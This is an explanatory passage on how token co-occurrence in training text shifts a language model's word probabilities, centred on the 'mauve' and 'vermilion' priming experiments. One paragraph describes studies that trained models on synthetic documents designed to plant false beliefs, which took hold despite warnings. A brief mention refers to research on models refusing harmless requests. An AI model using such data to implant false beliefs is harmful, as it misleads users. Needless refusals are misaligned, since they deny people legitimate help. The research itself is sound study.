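# How token co-occurrence in training text can give language models lasting preferences for neutral words

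## What it means for a language model to prefer a word

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to do this by training on enormous collections of writing. As a side effect, a model can become more likely to produce a word simply because the word appeared in its training text. For example, after training on the sentence "The colour was mauve", a model may give "mauve" slightly more probability when someone later asks about the colour of a curtain or a car. "Mauve" is a neutral word in this setting because nothing in the training ties its use to reward, approval or harm. Experiments have so far only partly established how large this change is, how far it spreads and how long it lasts.

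### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. The textbook's German example, the title of a paper by Einstein, has 12 words and 27 tokens. A rare English word can also take up several tokens, and its probability is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything before it. The examples below treat "mauve" as a single token.

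At every position in a text, the model computes a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising one word's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

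To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Most systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02.

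### One training step on one sentence

Suppose the training text contains "The colour was mauve". The model receives "The" and computes probabilities for the next token, then does the same for "The colour" and for "The colour was". The correct answer at each position is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The training procedure then calculates a loss, which measures how bad the prediction was. For next-token prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "mauve" a probability of one in a thousand after "The colour was", the loss there is about 6.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At a probability of one half it would be 0.7, and at certainty it would be zero.

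Next, a procedure called backpropagation works out, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss at the last word falls only when "mauve" becomes more probable after "The colour was", so training on this sentence adjusts the weights to make "mauve" more probable there, which leaves less probability for "blue", "grey" and all other words. The next section gives the equations.

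Each training step lowers the average loss over a whole batch of text, so a single sentence is only part of what determines the update. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each update processed 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Four tokens about mauve would make up roughly one part in 500,000 of such a batch, and another text in the batch might contain "The colour was blue", which would make the model less likely to choose "mauve". Each appearance of a text in a batch counts as one exposure, so ten appearances of an identical text are ten exposures.

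### Why the loss contains no verdict

This calculation is the same whether or not the writer liked mauve. Three texts could begin "The colour was mauve" and continue with a compliment, an insult and the price of the paint, respectively. A model of this kind predicts from left to right, so its prediction of "mauve" depends only on "The colour was". The loss at that word, and the resulting push on the model's weights, are therefore identical in all three texts.

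Training on a sentence that contains "mauve" makes the word more probable in that context, even if an earlier part of the text expresses a negative opinion. For example, training on "Nobody should paint a bedroom mauve" makes "mauve" more probable after "Nobody should paint a bedroom". An earlier opinion does change the context. After "The room was hideous. The colour was", "mauve" may start out more or less probable than it would without the opinion, and the update will most directly affect similar contexts. The model can also learn the opinion, because the critical words have their own losses, so training on insults to mauve makes insults more probable after "mauve". A single training step can therefore make a model more likely to mention a colour and more likely to disparage it.

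Experiments with false statements support the same conclusion. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents with explicit warnings that they were false, such as a notice that the text was a synthetic document inserted to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models easily recognised the documents as false, yet training on them still changed what the models stated as fact. The warnings weakened the effect only for the most egregious claims. Apparently, the false claims failed to take hold only when the model treated them during training as a role to play. These experiments used sets of documents about invented facts, so they support the point about a single neutral word only indirectly.

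People's judgements affect pretraining, the long first stage of next-token training, through the choice of text. Developers filter out duplicates, adult content and material that a classifier marks as toxic, then apply the same loss to whatever remains. Instruction tuning, in which developers continue training on written instructions and answers, also uses that loss, but only on the answers.

Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that training on rewards uses the same gradient as next-token training, except that each response is weighted in proportion to its reward, a score that often comes from a second model trained on human comparisons. A negative weight reverses the update, so this training can make a response less probable because someone disliked it, which a next-token loss cannot do.

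### Output preference and how to measure it

An output preference is a model's stable tendency to give one word more probability than comparable alternatives. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or wishes. In "preference alignment", the word refers instead to the preferences of the people or models that rank answers. Preference alignment is a stage of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

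Researchers can measure an output preference in several ways, which may give different results. The most sensitive is to compare the word's probability on a fixed set of prompts before and after training. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) did this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* with twelve keywords, including "mauve". Their prompts were sentence openings such as "The color of polluted water is", which shared only the theme of colour with the training text. For each prompt, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaged these ratios. They call a rise in probability priming, a term from psychology. A few prompts on which the word was very unlikely before training can dominate the average.

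The researcher can let the model answer the same prompt many times and count how often the word appears, which is closer to what a user sees. Sun and colleagues confirmed that the keyword was sampled more often when its probability was higher. However, the count depends on the decoding method, and a rare word needs a great many samples before it appears at all.

In a forced choice, the researcher compares the probabilities of two candidate words. Jurafsky and Martin use this method to classify opinions, by checking whether "positive" or "negative" is more probable after a sentence that asks for the sentiment of a remark. The same comparison between "mauve" and "lilac" shows which colour name the model favours, even if both are unlikely.

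These measures can diverge widely. Suppose training raises the probability of "mauve" on some prompt from one in a million to one in ten thousand, while "lilac" stays at one in a hundred thousand.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "mauve" | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected uses of "mauve" in 1,000 sampled answers | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share of "mauve" in a forced choice with "lilac" | 9% | 91% |

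The probability has risen a hundredfold, or by 4.6 nats, and the forced choice has flipped. Someone who reads a thousand answers still has about a 90% chance of never seeing the word. Greedy decoding will never produce it, and a low temperature makes it even rarer. But a service that answers the prompt a million times a day would go from producing "mauve" about once a day to about a hundred times. Readers can therefore infer little about visible behaviour from a reported hundredfold rise unless they also know the starting probability.

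The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) found that their measures captured largely complementary information, and they warn against relying on any single one. They also argue that a test of word knowledge should cover contexts where the word fits and contexts where it does not. For "mauve", this means testing prompts about countries or jobs as well as paint. A rise only on colour prompts suggests a change in which colour the model names, whereas a rise on all prompts would be a cruder effect, with the word appearing where no colour belongs.

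### Three claims that need separate evidence

The idea that a word's mere appearance in training text can create a lasting output preference combines three claims.

Because of how a training step works, a single exposure to a text almost inevitably changes a model's probabilities, but the size of the change is an open question. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure to a previously unseen document raised its log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, or about 2 per cent in the probability of a typical token. This figure is an average over whole documents, including common words, and was measured on the text the model was trained on, so it does not show how the probability of one surprising word changes on a new prompt.

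Another claim is that the shift extends to other prompts and related words. A model could in principle raise the probability of "mauve" only after "The colour was", which would mean it had memorised a phrase without acquiring a general tendency. Evidence of spread has to come from prompts absent from the training text, like those Sun and colleagues used. Their main experiments repeated each text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, so they provide evidence about spread but not about the effect of a single exposure. The researchers tracked the keyword itself, so testing whether "lilac" becomes more likely along with "mauve" would require another measurement.

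The last claim is that the change persists. Every later training step alters the same weights and may undo earlier changes, so a measurement taken immediately after the exposure can overstate the lasting effect. A proper test repeats the measurement after more training on unrelated text, and again after post-training. It also has to separate changes in the weights from the influence of a prompt. A model may well use the word "mauve" after a user mentions it, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting doesn't change the weights, and the prompt's influence ends with the conversation.

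No published experiment appears to test all three claims together on one neutral word. The sections that follow take them separately.

### Frequency, co-occurrence and a single exposure

Raw frequency, co-occurrence and exposure are distinct, though discussions of this subject often confuse them. Raw frequency is how often a word occurs in all the training text. Two tokens co-occur when they appear near each other in the same text, whatever the text asserts about them. An exposure is a single event in training, in which the model processes a passage containing the word. Adding a thousand articles about mauve aircraft would raise the frequency of "mauve" and its co-occurrence with "aircraft", but not its co-occurrence with "curtain". A single exposure to a sentence about mauve curtains would barely change any of these totals, but it would still adjust the model's weights.

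Frequency and co-occurrence matter throughout training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 saved stages of models in training, on over 110,000 tokens of English, and compared each word's probability under the model with three quantities: the word's raw frequency, its probability given the few words just before it (according to counts of word sequences in the training text), and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words. Together the three explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' word probabilities. Early in training the predictions followed raw frequency most closely, and later they followed longer and longer word sequences.

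The three quantities are hard to separate. One of the similarity measures correlated with raw frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, so an apparent effect of related context may partly be an effect of word frequency. The results are also correlational and reflect a very large number of exposures. They help explain why a model gives "blue" a higher probability than "mauve" on most prompts, a difference that may simply reflect how people write accurately. To measure a particular text's contribution, a researcher has to compare the model just before and just after training on it, or compare two models whose training differed only in that text.

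## How one training step on one sentence changes other completions

The training step that makes "mauve" more probable after "The colour was" also changes the model's predictions after other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for every prediction. A change to the last layer makes "mauve" more probable after other prompts. A change to the layers below can also make related words, such as "lilac", more probable.

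### The last layer carries the word to other prompts

After processing "The colour was", the model has turned the text into a vector, or list of numbers, known as the hidden state. The last layer holds a vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, known as the token's output embedding. To compute the logit of "mauve", the model takes the dot product of the hidden state and the output embedding of "mauve": it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. If W is the table of all output embeddings and h is the hidden state, the logits z are

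z = W h

Let hᵤ be the hidden state after the training context and pᵤ the probabilities the model assigns there. Let y be a vector with a 1 in the position of the word that actually came next and a 0 everywhere else. With the usual next-token loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is simply pᵤ − y. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, holds the hidden state fixed and applies one step of gradient descent to the last layer, with learning rate η:

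change in W = η (y − pᵤ) hᵤᵀ

The step therefore adds a scaled copy of the hidden state to the embedding of "mauve". It subtracts a copy from every other word's embedding, in proportion to the probability the model gave that word. On another prompt, with hidden state hₒ, the logits change by

change in z = η (hᵤ · hₒ) (y − pᵤ)

The change in a word's logit is the product of the learning rate, the prediction error, and the dot product of the hidden states from the training sentence and the new context. The logit of "mauve" therefore rises in every context where that dot product is positive.

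Suppose that η (hᵤ · hₒ) is 2 for the prompt "The colour of the curtain was", and that before the training step the model gave "mauve" a probability of 0.001 both there and in the training context. The step raises the logit of "mauve" on this prompt by 2 × 0.999, or about 2. If the other logits stay the same, its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.0073, which is slightly less than *e*² (7.39) times as high because the probabilities must still add up to 1. On a dissimilar prompt, such as "She works as a", the dot product might be a tenth as large. The logit would then rise by about 0.2, which multiplies the probability of "mauve" by only about 1.2.

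A real step usually has a much smaller effect, closer to the average rise of 2 per cent per token that Banaei and colleagues measured after one exposure.

The other logits also change. If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.3 in the training context, the step lowers the logit of "blue" on the curtain prompt by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. The logit of an unlikely word such as "lilac" barely falls, but it does not rise, so the last layer alone cannot explain how training on one word could raise the logit of a related one.

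Dot products between hidden states tend to be positive, so some of the effect probably reaches even dissimilar prompts. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a study of training on ranked answers, measured these dot products on a set of statements about whether the end justifies the means. Every pair of prompts had a positive dot product in all three models tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. But the prompts shared a subject and a format, so the result does not show how similar a model's hidden states are for a prompt about colours and a prompt about jobs.

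Ren illustrates the same kind of spread with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to label a picture of a 9 as "4", because the network processes the two shapes similarly. The step had almost no effect on its answer for a 0.

In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) trained a fresh copy of Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on each training example, with one pass and a batch size of 1. They then measured how the probabilities of other sentences changed. Most examples stated facts about invented things. The effects depended strongly on which words the sentences shared and only weakly on their meaning. For instance, training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made "A is bigger than C" no more likely than "C is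 bigger than A". Training also slightly changed the probability of an unrelated sentence about frogs and toads hibernating.

This is direct evidence that very few exposures can change a model's predictions for other sentences. But Matelsky and colleagues measured whole sentences built from the same templates and names, so their results do not isolate the effect on one neutral word in a new prompt. They also measured the effects straight after training, so their results do not show how long the effects last.

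### The layers below can raise related words

The same training step also adjusts the weights that produce the hidden state. The loss falls fastest when the hidden state moves towards the output embedding of "mauve" and away from the embeddings of the words the model had predicted. If w̄ is the average of all output embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, the direction of the push is

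w(mauve) − w̄

Moving the hidden state towards "mauve" also moves it towards any word whose embedding points in a similar direction. Suppose the embedding of "mauve" has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the embedding of "lilac", and that w̄ is close to zero because the embeddings of the predicted words point in many directions. If the training step raises the logit of "mauve" by 2, it raises the logit of "lilac" by 1.2. The probability of "lilac" then rises by a factor of about 3.3 (*e*^1.2) before renormalisation, even though the training sentence did not contain the word.

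The average embedding matters more when the model already expects a colour. In that case, most of the predicted words have embeddings fairly similar to those of both "mauve" and "lilac". To a first approximation, the change in a word's log-probability is then proportional to

(w(word) − w̄) · (w(mauve) − w̄)

Suppose w̄ has a dot product of 0.5 with the vectors for both "mauve" and "lilac", and 0.8 with itself. The product is 0.8 for "mauve" and 0.4 for "lilac", so the log-probability of "lilac" rises half as much as that of "mauve". The log-probability of a common colour close to the average, such as "blue", may fall. A related word becomes more likely only if it resembles "mauve" in ways that the words to which the model already gave high probability do not.

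*Unintentional Unalignment* provides evidence that these movements of the hidden state matter in real models. It examined direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. The models trained on a single prompt with two one-word answers, such as "Yes" and "No", but the probability of the preferred answer fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. The paper proves that this cannot happen in such a setting if the hidden state stays fixed and only the last layer changes. It also shows that words gain the most probability when their embeddings align with the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. In some runs, the probability went to words with the opposite meaning to the preferred answer.

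Preference training subtracts the embedding of one rejected answer, whereas next-token training subtracts the average embedding of all the predicted words. The results therefore support the idea that the hidden state plays a role, but do not measure how much "lilac" gains from a sentence about mauve.

For "lilac" to rise on a different prompt, the adjustment to the lower layers must also move that prompt's hidden state in roughly the same direction. *Unintentional Unalignment* models each prompt's hidden state as a separate adjustable quantity, so moving one leaves the others unchanged. In a real network, all prompts share the lower layers, so moving one hidden state can move others. The spread to related words on new prompts therefore depends on how similar the words are and how similar the prompts are, and it may be considerably weaker than the spread of "mauve" itself.

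### Similar embeddings come from earlier co-occurrence

The last-layer update helps explain why "mauve" and "lilac" would have similar embeddings. Every time "mauve" follows a context in the training text, the training step adds a copy of that context's hidden state to the embedding of "mauve". If "lilac" follows similar contexts, its embedding accumulates similar copies. This can happen even if the two words never appear in the same sentence, as long as both appear with words like "curtain", "dress" and "pale".

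Levy and Goldberg gave a precise version of this idea in 2014 for word2vec, an earlier method that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. They showed that, with enough dimensions, one common form of the method makes the dot product between a word's vector and a neighbour's vector equal to their pointwise mutual information, minus a constant. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

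PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Two words have a PMI of zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict. If "mauve" appears near "curtain" ten times as often as that, their PMI is ln 10, or about 2.3. PMI divides by the frequencies of both words, so a word does not score highly merely for being common. Two words have similar vectors when they have similar scores with the same neighbours.

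Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are more complicated than word2vec. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) proves a related result for a simplified transformer with one layer. Each artificial training document drew its words from a few topics, and no word belonged to more than one topic. The network learned to fill in hidden words while its attention mechanism, which normally sets how much weight each word in the text receives, was held fixed. In the best solution, the embeddings of words from the same topic had a larger average dot product than those of words from different topics. The network used the same embeddings for input and output, so the result applies to the vectors that determine the logits.

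Li and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia. The embeddings of "frog", "toad" and "lizard" resembled each other more than they resembled those of "Mozart" or "algebra". When they froze the embeddings of their simplified transformer, it learned the topics in its attention weights instead. A model can therefore record co-occurrence outside its embeddings too, and a later section covers evidence on where larger models store it.

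Related words also compete for the same positions. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, trained a six-layer version of BERT on Wikipedia and recorded which tokens it confused with each other when filling in a missing word. They found groups of directions, months, small numbers and Russian names, and one group of words with opposite meanings. The word "can" was grouped with the months because "may" is both a month and a verb similar to "can". A token has one output embedding for all its senses, so training on a text about the month of May could in principle also affect the verb.

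Most tokens, about 20,500, had no such group. The rest included 748 pairs and 120 groups of three. These numbers depend on how often the model has to confuse two tokens before they count as linked. Still, they suggest that strong gains for a related word may be limited to words with close substitutes, as colour names probably are. Tzach and colleagues did not test how a single training step changes these groups.

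### The general formula

The calculations so far treated the last layer and the layers below it separately. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a formula that covers all the weights together. For one training example u and another prompt o, the change in the log-probabilities is approximately

change in log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

The three terms have the following meanings:

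- G(u) is the prediction error on the training example, pᵤ − y. The minus sign at the front of the formula turns it into a push towards the word that actually came next.
- K(o, u) is a similarity kernel, a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the effect of a push on one word's logit in the training context on another word's logit on the new prompt. To calculate the kernel, one multiplies the gradients of the logits on the two prompts, taken with respect to every weight in the network.
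- A(o) is the softmax term, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities on the new prompt, from the change for each word. If all the logits rise by the same amount, no probability changes.

For a model with logits W h, the kernel splits into two parts:

K(o, u) = (hᵤ · hₒ) I + W J Wᵀ

The first part comes from the last layer. Its identity matrix, I, links each word only to itself, so this part can raise "mauve" on other prompts but not "lilac". The second part comes from the layers below. J describes how a push on the hidden state of the training context moves the hidden state of the other prompt, and the output embeddings on either side of J convert this movement into effects on related words.

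Ren mostly reduces the kernel to a single number for its overall size. This number helps estimate how strongly one prompt affects another, but it doesn't show which words gain. Predicting the change for "lilac" would require the individual entries of the table.

Each token in a sentence contributes its own error, and Ren's version of the formula for whole texts adds up these contributions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on stopping models from refusing harmless requests, avoids this sum by analysing only the first token of each answer.

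The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats log-probabilities as changing linearly with the weights. The terms it leaves out grow with the square of the learning rate, so they are usually negligible for small steps but can matter a great deal for large ones. Suppose a word starts at a probability of 0.3 and its logit rises by 2 while the others stay fixed. The approximation gives a log-probability rise of 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 nats, and therefore an impossible new probability of 1.2. The exact probability is 0.76. For a word starting at 0.001, the approximation gives a rise of 1.998 nats, very close to the exact figure of 1.994.

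For plain gradient descent, the approximation also predicts that if training on sentence A lowers the loss on sentence B by a certain amount, training on B will lower the loss on A by the same amount. Matelsky and colleagues found roughly this symmetry in a small image-recognition network. In Phi-3, the effects were generally asymmetrical. This could happen because the steps were too large for the approximation to hold, or because the optimizer rescaled the gradient before applying it. In either case, the simple formula cannot reliably predict exact changes in loss for a language model.

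The kernel also changes as the model learns. Ren assumes only that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable, so that the prompts most affected by an example at one point in training will still be among the most affected later. In the digit-recognition experiment, the ranking was fairly stable after the first 30 or so of 1,000 passes through the data. Ren argues that the assumption is often reasonable when fine-tuning a language model, but is less sure of it when training substantially changes the network's internal representations. A kernel measured at one point in pretraining may therefore poorly predict the effect of the same sentence much later.

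### Surprise matters more after repeated steps

If everything else is equal, a single training step raises the log-probability of two very unlikely words by almost exactly the same amount, even if one is much more surprising than the other. This is because the error on the correct word is nearly the same in both cases. It is 0.999 for a word with probability 0.001 and 0.99999 for a word with probability 0.00001, a difference of only 0.1 per cent.

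The difference appears over repeated training steps, because the rarer word starts at a lower probability. The loss is 6.9 nats at a probability of 0.001 and 11.5 nats at 0.00001. The table below shows what happens in the training context if each step raises the word's logit by 0.5 times the remaining error and the other logits stay fixed.

| Steps | Probability, starting at 0.001 | Increase | Probability, starting at 0.00001 | Increase |
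|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 1.6-fold | 0.000016 | 1.6-fold |
| 4 | 0.0073 | 7.3-fold | 0.000074 | 7.4-fold |
| 8 | 0.050 | 50-fold | 0.00055 | 55-fold |
| 16 | 0.53 | 530-fold | 0.028 | 2,800-fold |
| 25 | 0.82 | 820-fold | 0.52 | 52,000-fold |

For the first eight steps, the two words rise at almost the same rate. After that, the model predicts the more common word fairly well, so the error shrinks and training raises that word less, while the rarer word keeps rising by nearly the full amount.

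This also affects other prompts, because the logit changes there depend on the error in the training context. By step 25, the logit of the more common word has risen by 8.4 and that of the rarer word by 11.6. On a prompt with half the similarity, the rises would be 4.2 and 5.8, which would multiply the words' probabilities by about 67 and 330 before renormalisation. This may explain part of the link that Sun and colleagues measured between surprise and priming after 20 to 40 repeats, which the next section describes. It does not predict a similar link after one exposure.

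Repeated training on the same text can also reverse its effect on related text. Ren trained language models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of other answers over several passes. Rephrased versions of a trained answer became more probable at first, then less probable. Ren attributes the initial rise to their similarity to the trained answer, which raises their probability while the prediction error is large. Once the model predicts the trained answer well, this effect weakens, and further increases in the trained answer's probability lower the probabilities of the alternatives. Scrambled, ungrammatical answers were too dissimilar to get the initial increase, so they became less probable throughout.

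By analogy, "lilac" might become more likely after the first few exposures to "mauve" and less likely after later ones. The experiment used whole answers, so this is a prediction. It suggests that researchers should measure related words at several points during training, since a single measurement at the end could miss an early rise.

Ren also paired questions with the answers to different training questions. The model became steadily more likely to give these wrong answers. Training on an answer apparently raised its probability after other questions too, which is the kind of spread the formula predicts. Again, this happened over repeated passes, and the model saw each answer once per pass.

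### Batch size, learning rate and momentum

The formula describes a step on one example. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, a text in a batch of eight equally long texts has one eighth of the effect it would have alone. Matelsky and colleagues used a batch size of 1, Sun and colleagues used a batch size of 8, and Banaei and colleagues studied batches of about 2.1 million tokens. The effect of one exposure can therefore differ greatly between experiments.

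The learning rate scales the logit change. In the curtain example, halving the learning rate would reduce the logit rise from 2 to 1 and the resulting probability from 0.0073 to 0.0027. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it towards the end. A sentence that appears near the end may therefore cause a smaller immediate change, although fewer steps remain to undo it.

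Momentum spreads a sentence's effect over many updates. An optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, often uses a running average of recent gradients. In a common setting, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the current update, 0.09 in the next, and 0.081 in the one after that, shrinking by a tenth each time. A tenth of the sentence's direct effect therefore comes in the step that processes it, about half within seven updates, and 90 per cent within 22. Some versions of momentum add the gradients up without averaging them. The newest gradient then has a weight of 1 in the current update, and its total effect eventually reaches ten times that first contribution unless the developer lowers the learning rate to compensate.

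Ren points out that the formula has no term for momentum. With momentum, a measurement taken right after training on a sentence can miss most of that sentence's effect and instead capture the delayed effects of earlier batches. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two runs that differ only in that sentence and measuring both over several later updates.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, also divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. A rare word's output embedding receives very little gradient in most batches, so this typical size is small. Dividing by it enlarges the update when the word does appear, which may offset part of the dilution in a large batch. A rare word's embedding could therefore move more under Adam than the simple formula suggests, even though the word's prediction error is no larger.

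Later batches also change the word's logit. Suppose "mauve" has a probability of 0.001 and a later sentence has a similar context but ends in "blue". Through the last layer, this sentence lowers the logit of "mauve" by only about a thousandth of the amount that the original sentence raised it. Canceling the original increase would take about a thousand such sentences, which is the right ratio for a word that should follow such contexts once in a thousand times.

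In practice the change could fade much sooner. Training on "blue" also raises the logit of "blue", which takes probability from every other word, and shifts the hidden state. How that shift affects "mauve" depends on the embeddings, and the effect does not shrink just because "mauve" is unlikely.

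## The vermilion experiment

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model on a short, strange text about hurricanes that ended by linking joy to the colour vermilion. When they then gave the model the opening "The color of polluted water is", it answered that the colour is often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". The model also described sand and human skin as vermilion, although nothing in the text connected the colour with any of these. In some cases, vermilion replaced an answer that the model had previously given a high probability, such as grey for sand.

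Sun and colleagues released the study in April 2025 and presented it that year at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Of the published experiments, it appears to come closest to directly testing whether training on a word in one text makes that word more probable on unrelated prompts.

### Twelve keywords in 1,320 texts

The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts that each contain one of 12 keywords.

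| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Every keyword has 110 texts, ten of each of 11 kinds. The plainest are true statements, such as "Most states require a bachelor degree to become a teacher." There are also dull stories, rambling stories, invented archaeological discoveries and stories crowded with characters. Other texts make false or fantastical claims, such as that a compass needle settles in the direction of the nearest haggis. The strangest are fantastical stories with their words in random order.

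The keyword comes at the end, so the model has processed the rest of the text before it predicts it. The researchers told Gemini to use the keyword in a reasonable, truthful way in the true and dull texts, but in "a really unnatural way" in several of the stranger kinds. The same word could therefore be fairly predictable in one text and very surprising in another.

The keywords were neutral, but most of the texts also made claims about them, so a model might have learned a false fact as well as a co-occurrence. The shuffled texts avoid this problem because they make no claims, but the main analysis pools them with the other kinds.

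### One text at a time

In each run, the researchers added a single Outlandish text to otherwise ordinary training. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other seven came from either Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, or Wikipedia. Alpaca runs used 20 exposures to the text. Most Wikipedia runs used 40, though 20 were enough to show the main result there too. The researchers used the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate of 0.00005.

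The researchers repeated this separately for each text, so a full set of results took 1,320 runs. They tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned on instructions (FLAN), a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 7 billion. To save computing time, they used only four of the 12 keywords in several follow-up tests.

These conditions favour a large effect. The text supplied one in eight examples in each batch, a far larger share than a single text has in a pretraining batch. The results show what concentrated fine-tuning on a text can do, but they probably overstate the effect the same text would have in the middle of pretraining.

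### The memorization and priming scores

The memorization score that Sun and colleagues used is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, in the text's own context:

memorization = P_after(keyword | training context) / P_before(keyword | training context)

The priming score, introduced earlier, averages the same ratio over other prompts with the same theme:

priming = average over prompts of [ P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt) ]

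A score of 1 means no change. If "vermilion" has a probability of 0.00001 at the end of the hurricane text before training and 0.5 afterwards, the memorization score is 50,000. For the priming score, suppose three colour prompts have the following probabilities.

| Prompt about the colour of | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 |
| Polluted water | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 400 |
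| A sunset | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 |

The priming score is the average of 20, 400 and 3, which is 141. The polluted-water prompt contributes about 95 per cent of it, because "vermilion" was least likely there to begin with. But the word gained the most probability on the sunset prompt, and its average probability across the three prompts rose only 3.6-fold. A priming score of 141 therefore does not mean that someone asking about colours would see "vermilion" 141 times as often.

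This weighting is less of a problem when researchers compare texts that share a keyword. They start from the same model and use the same colour prompts for all 110 vermilion texts, so the "before" column is identical for all of them. Any difference in the texts' scores must come from the "after" column.

Comparisons between keywords are less reliable. A word with a probability of 0.1 on some prompt can become at most ten times as likely, while a word at 0.00001 can become 100,000 times as likely. A rare word would therefore tend to have both a low probability in its training texts and a higher possible priming score, even if surprise had no effect on priming. To allow a fair comparison, Sun and colleagues gave each of the 12 keywords its own large group of texts and plotted the keywords separately.

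### Surprising keywords spread further

The researchers tested whether they could predict priming before training began. They took eight measurements of each text, including its length, readability, the model's average loss on it, and the probability and entropy at the keyword. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many words rather than strongly expecting one or two. They correlated each measurement with the logarithm of the priming score.

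The keyword's probability before training was the best predictor on average. The lower the probability the model gave the word at the end of the text, the more that word's probability rose on other prompts. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave very similar results.

Sun and colleagues also noticed a threshold in the keyword's probability before training, at about 0.001. Texts caused priming when the probability was below this level, but very little when it was above. The same pattern appeared in all three model families, both sizes of PaLM 2, and training on both Alpaca and Wikipedia. The researchers present the threshold as an empirical observation, and no theory they discuss predicts its value.

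After training on a colour, priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs, but it did not vanish. The researchers measured this in generated text, sampling the next ten tokens at a temperature of 1 and counting how often the keyword appeared. The result suggests that training mainly changed which colour the model named, with a smaller general rise in its use of the word.

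The researchers also trained on two texts at once, pairing each text with one from a different theme and putting both into every batch. Each text still caused about as much priming as it did alone, and keyword probability still predicted how much.

They also tried putting the text in the prompt, with no training on it. They introduced it as a strange new story that was true and had numerous strange consequences, then added one of the usual openings about a colour, place, job or food. Keyword probability had a much weaker relation to priming here, although some of the relation remained for certain words, such as "electrician". The prompt also differed from the training condition because it mentioned strange consequences and contained the text once instead of 20 times. Still, the result suggests that priming through the weights does not simply reproduce prompt leakage, which a later section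 covers.

No independent team appears to have repeated the Outlandish runs. The closest confirmation comes from *Believe It or Not*, which used training on a much larger scale. Its models, trained on documents about an invented fact, later mentioned the fact in contexts where the original model would not. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made this less common. Each Outlandish text already shared its batch with seven ordinary examples, so moderate dilution evidently does not prevent priming.

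### Few exposures and related words

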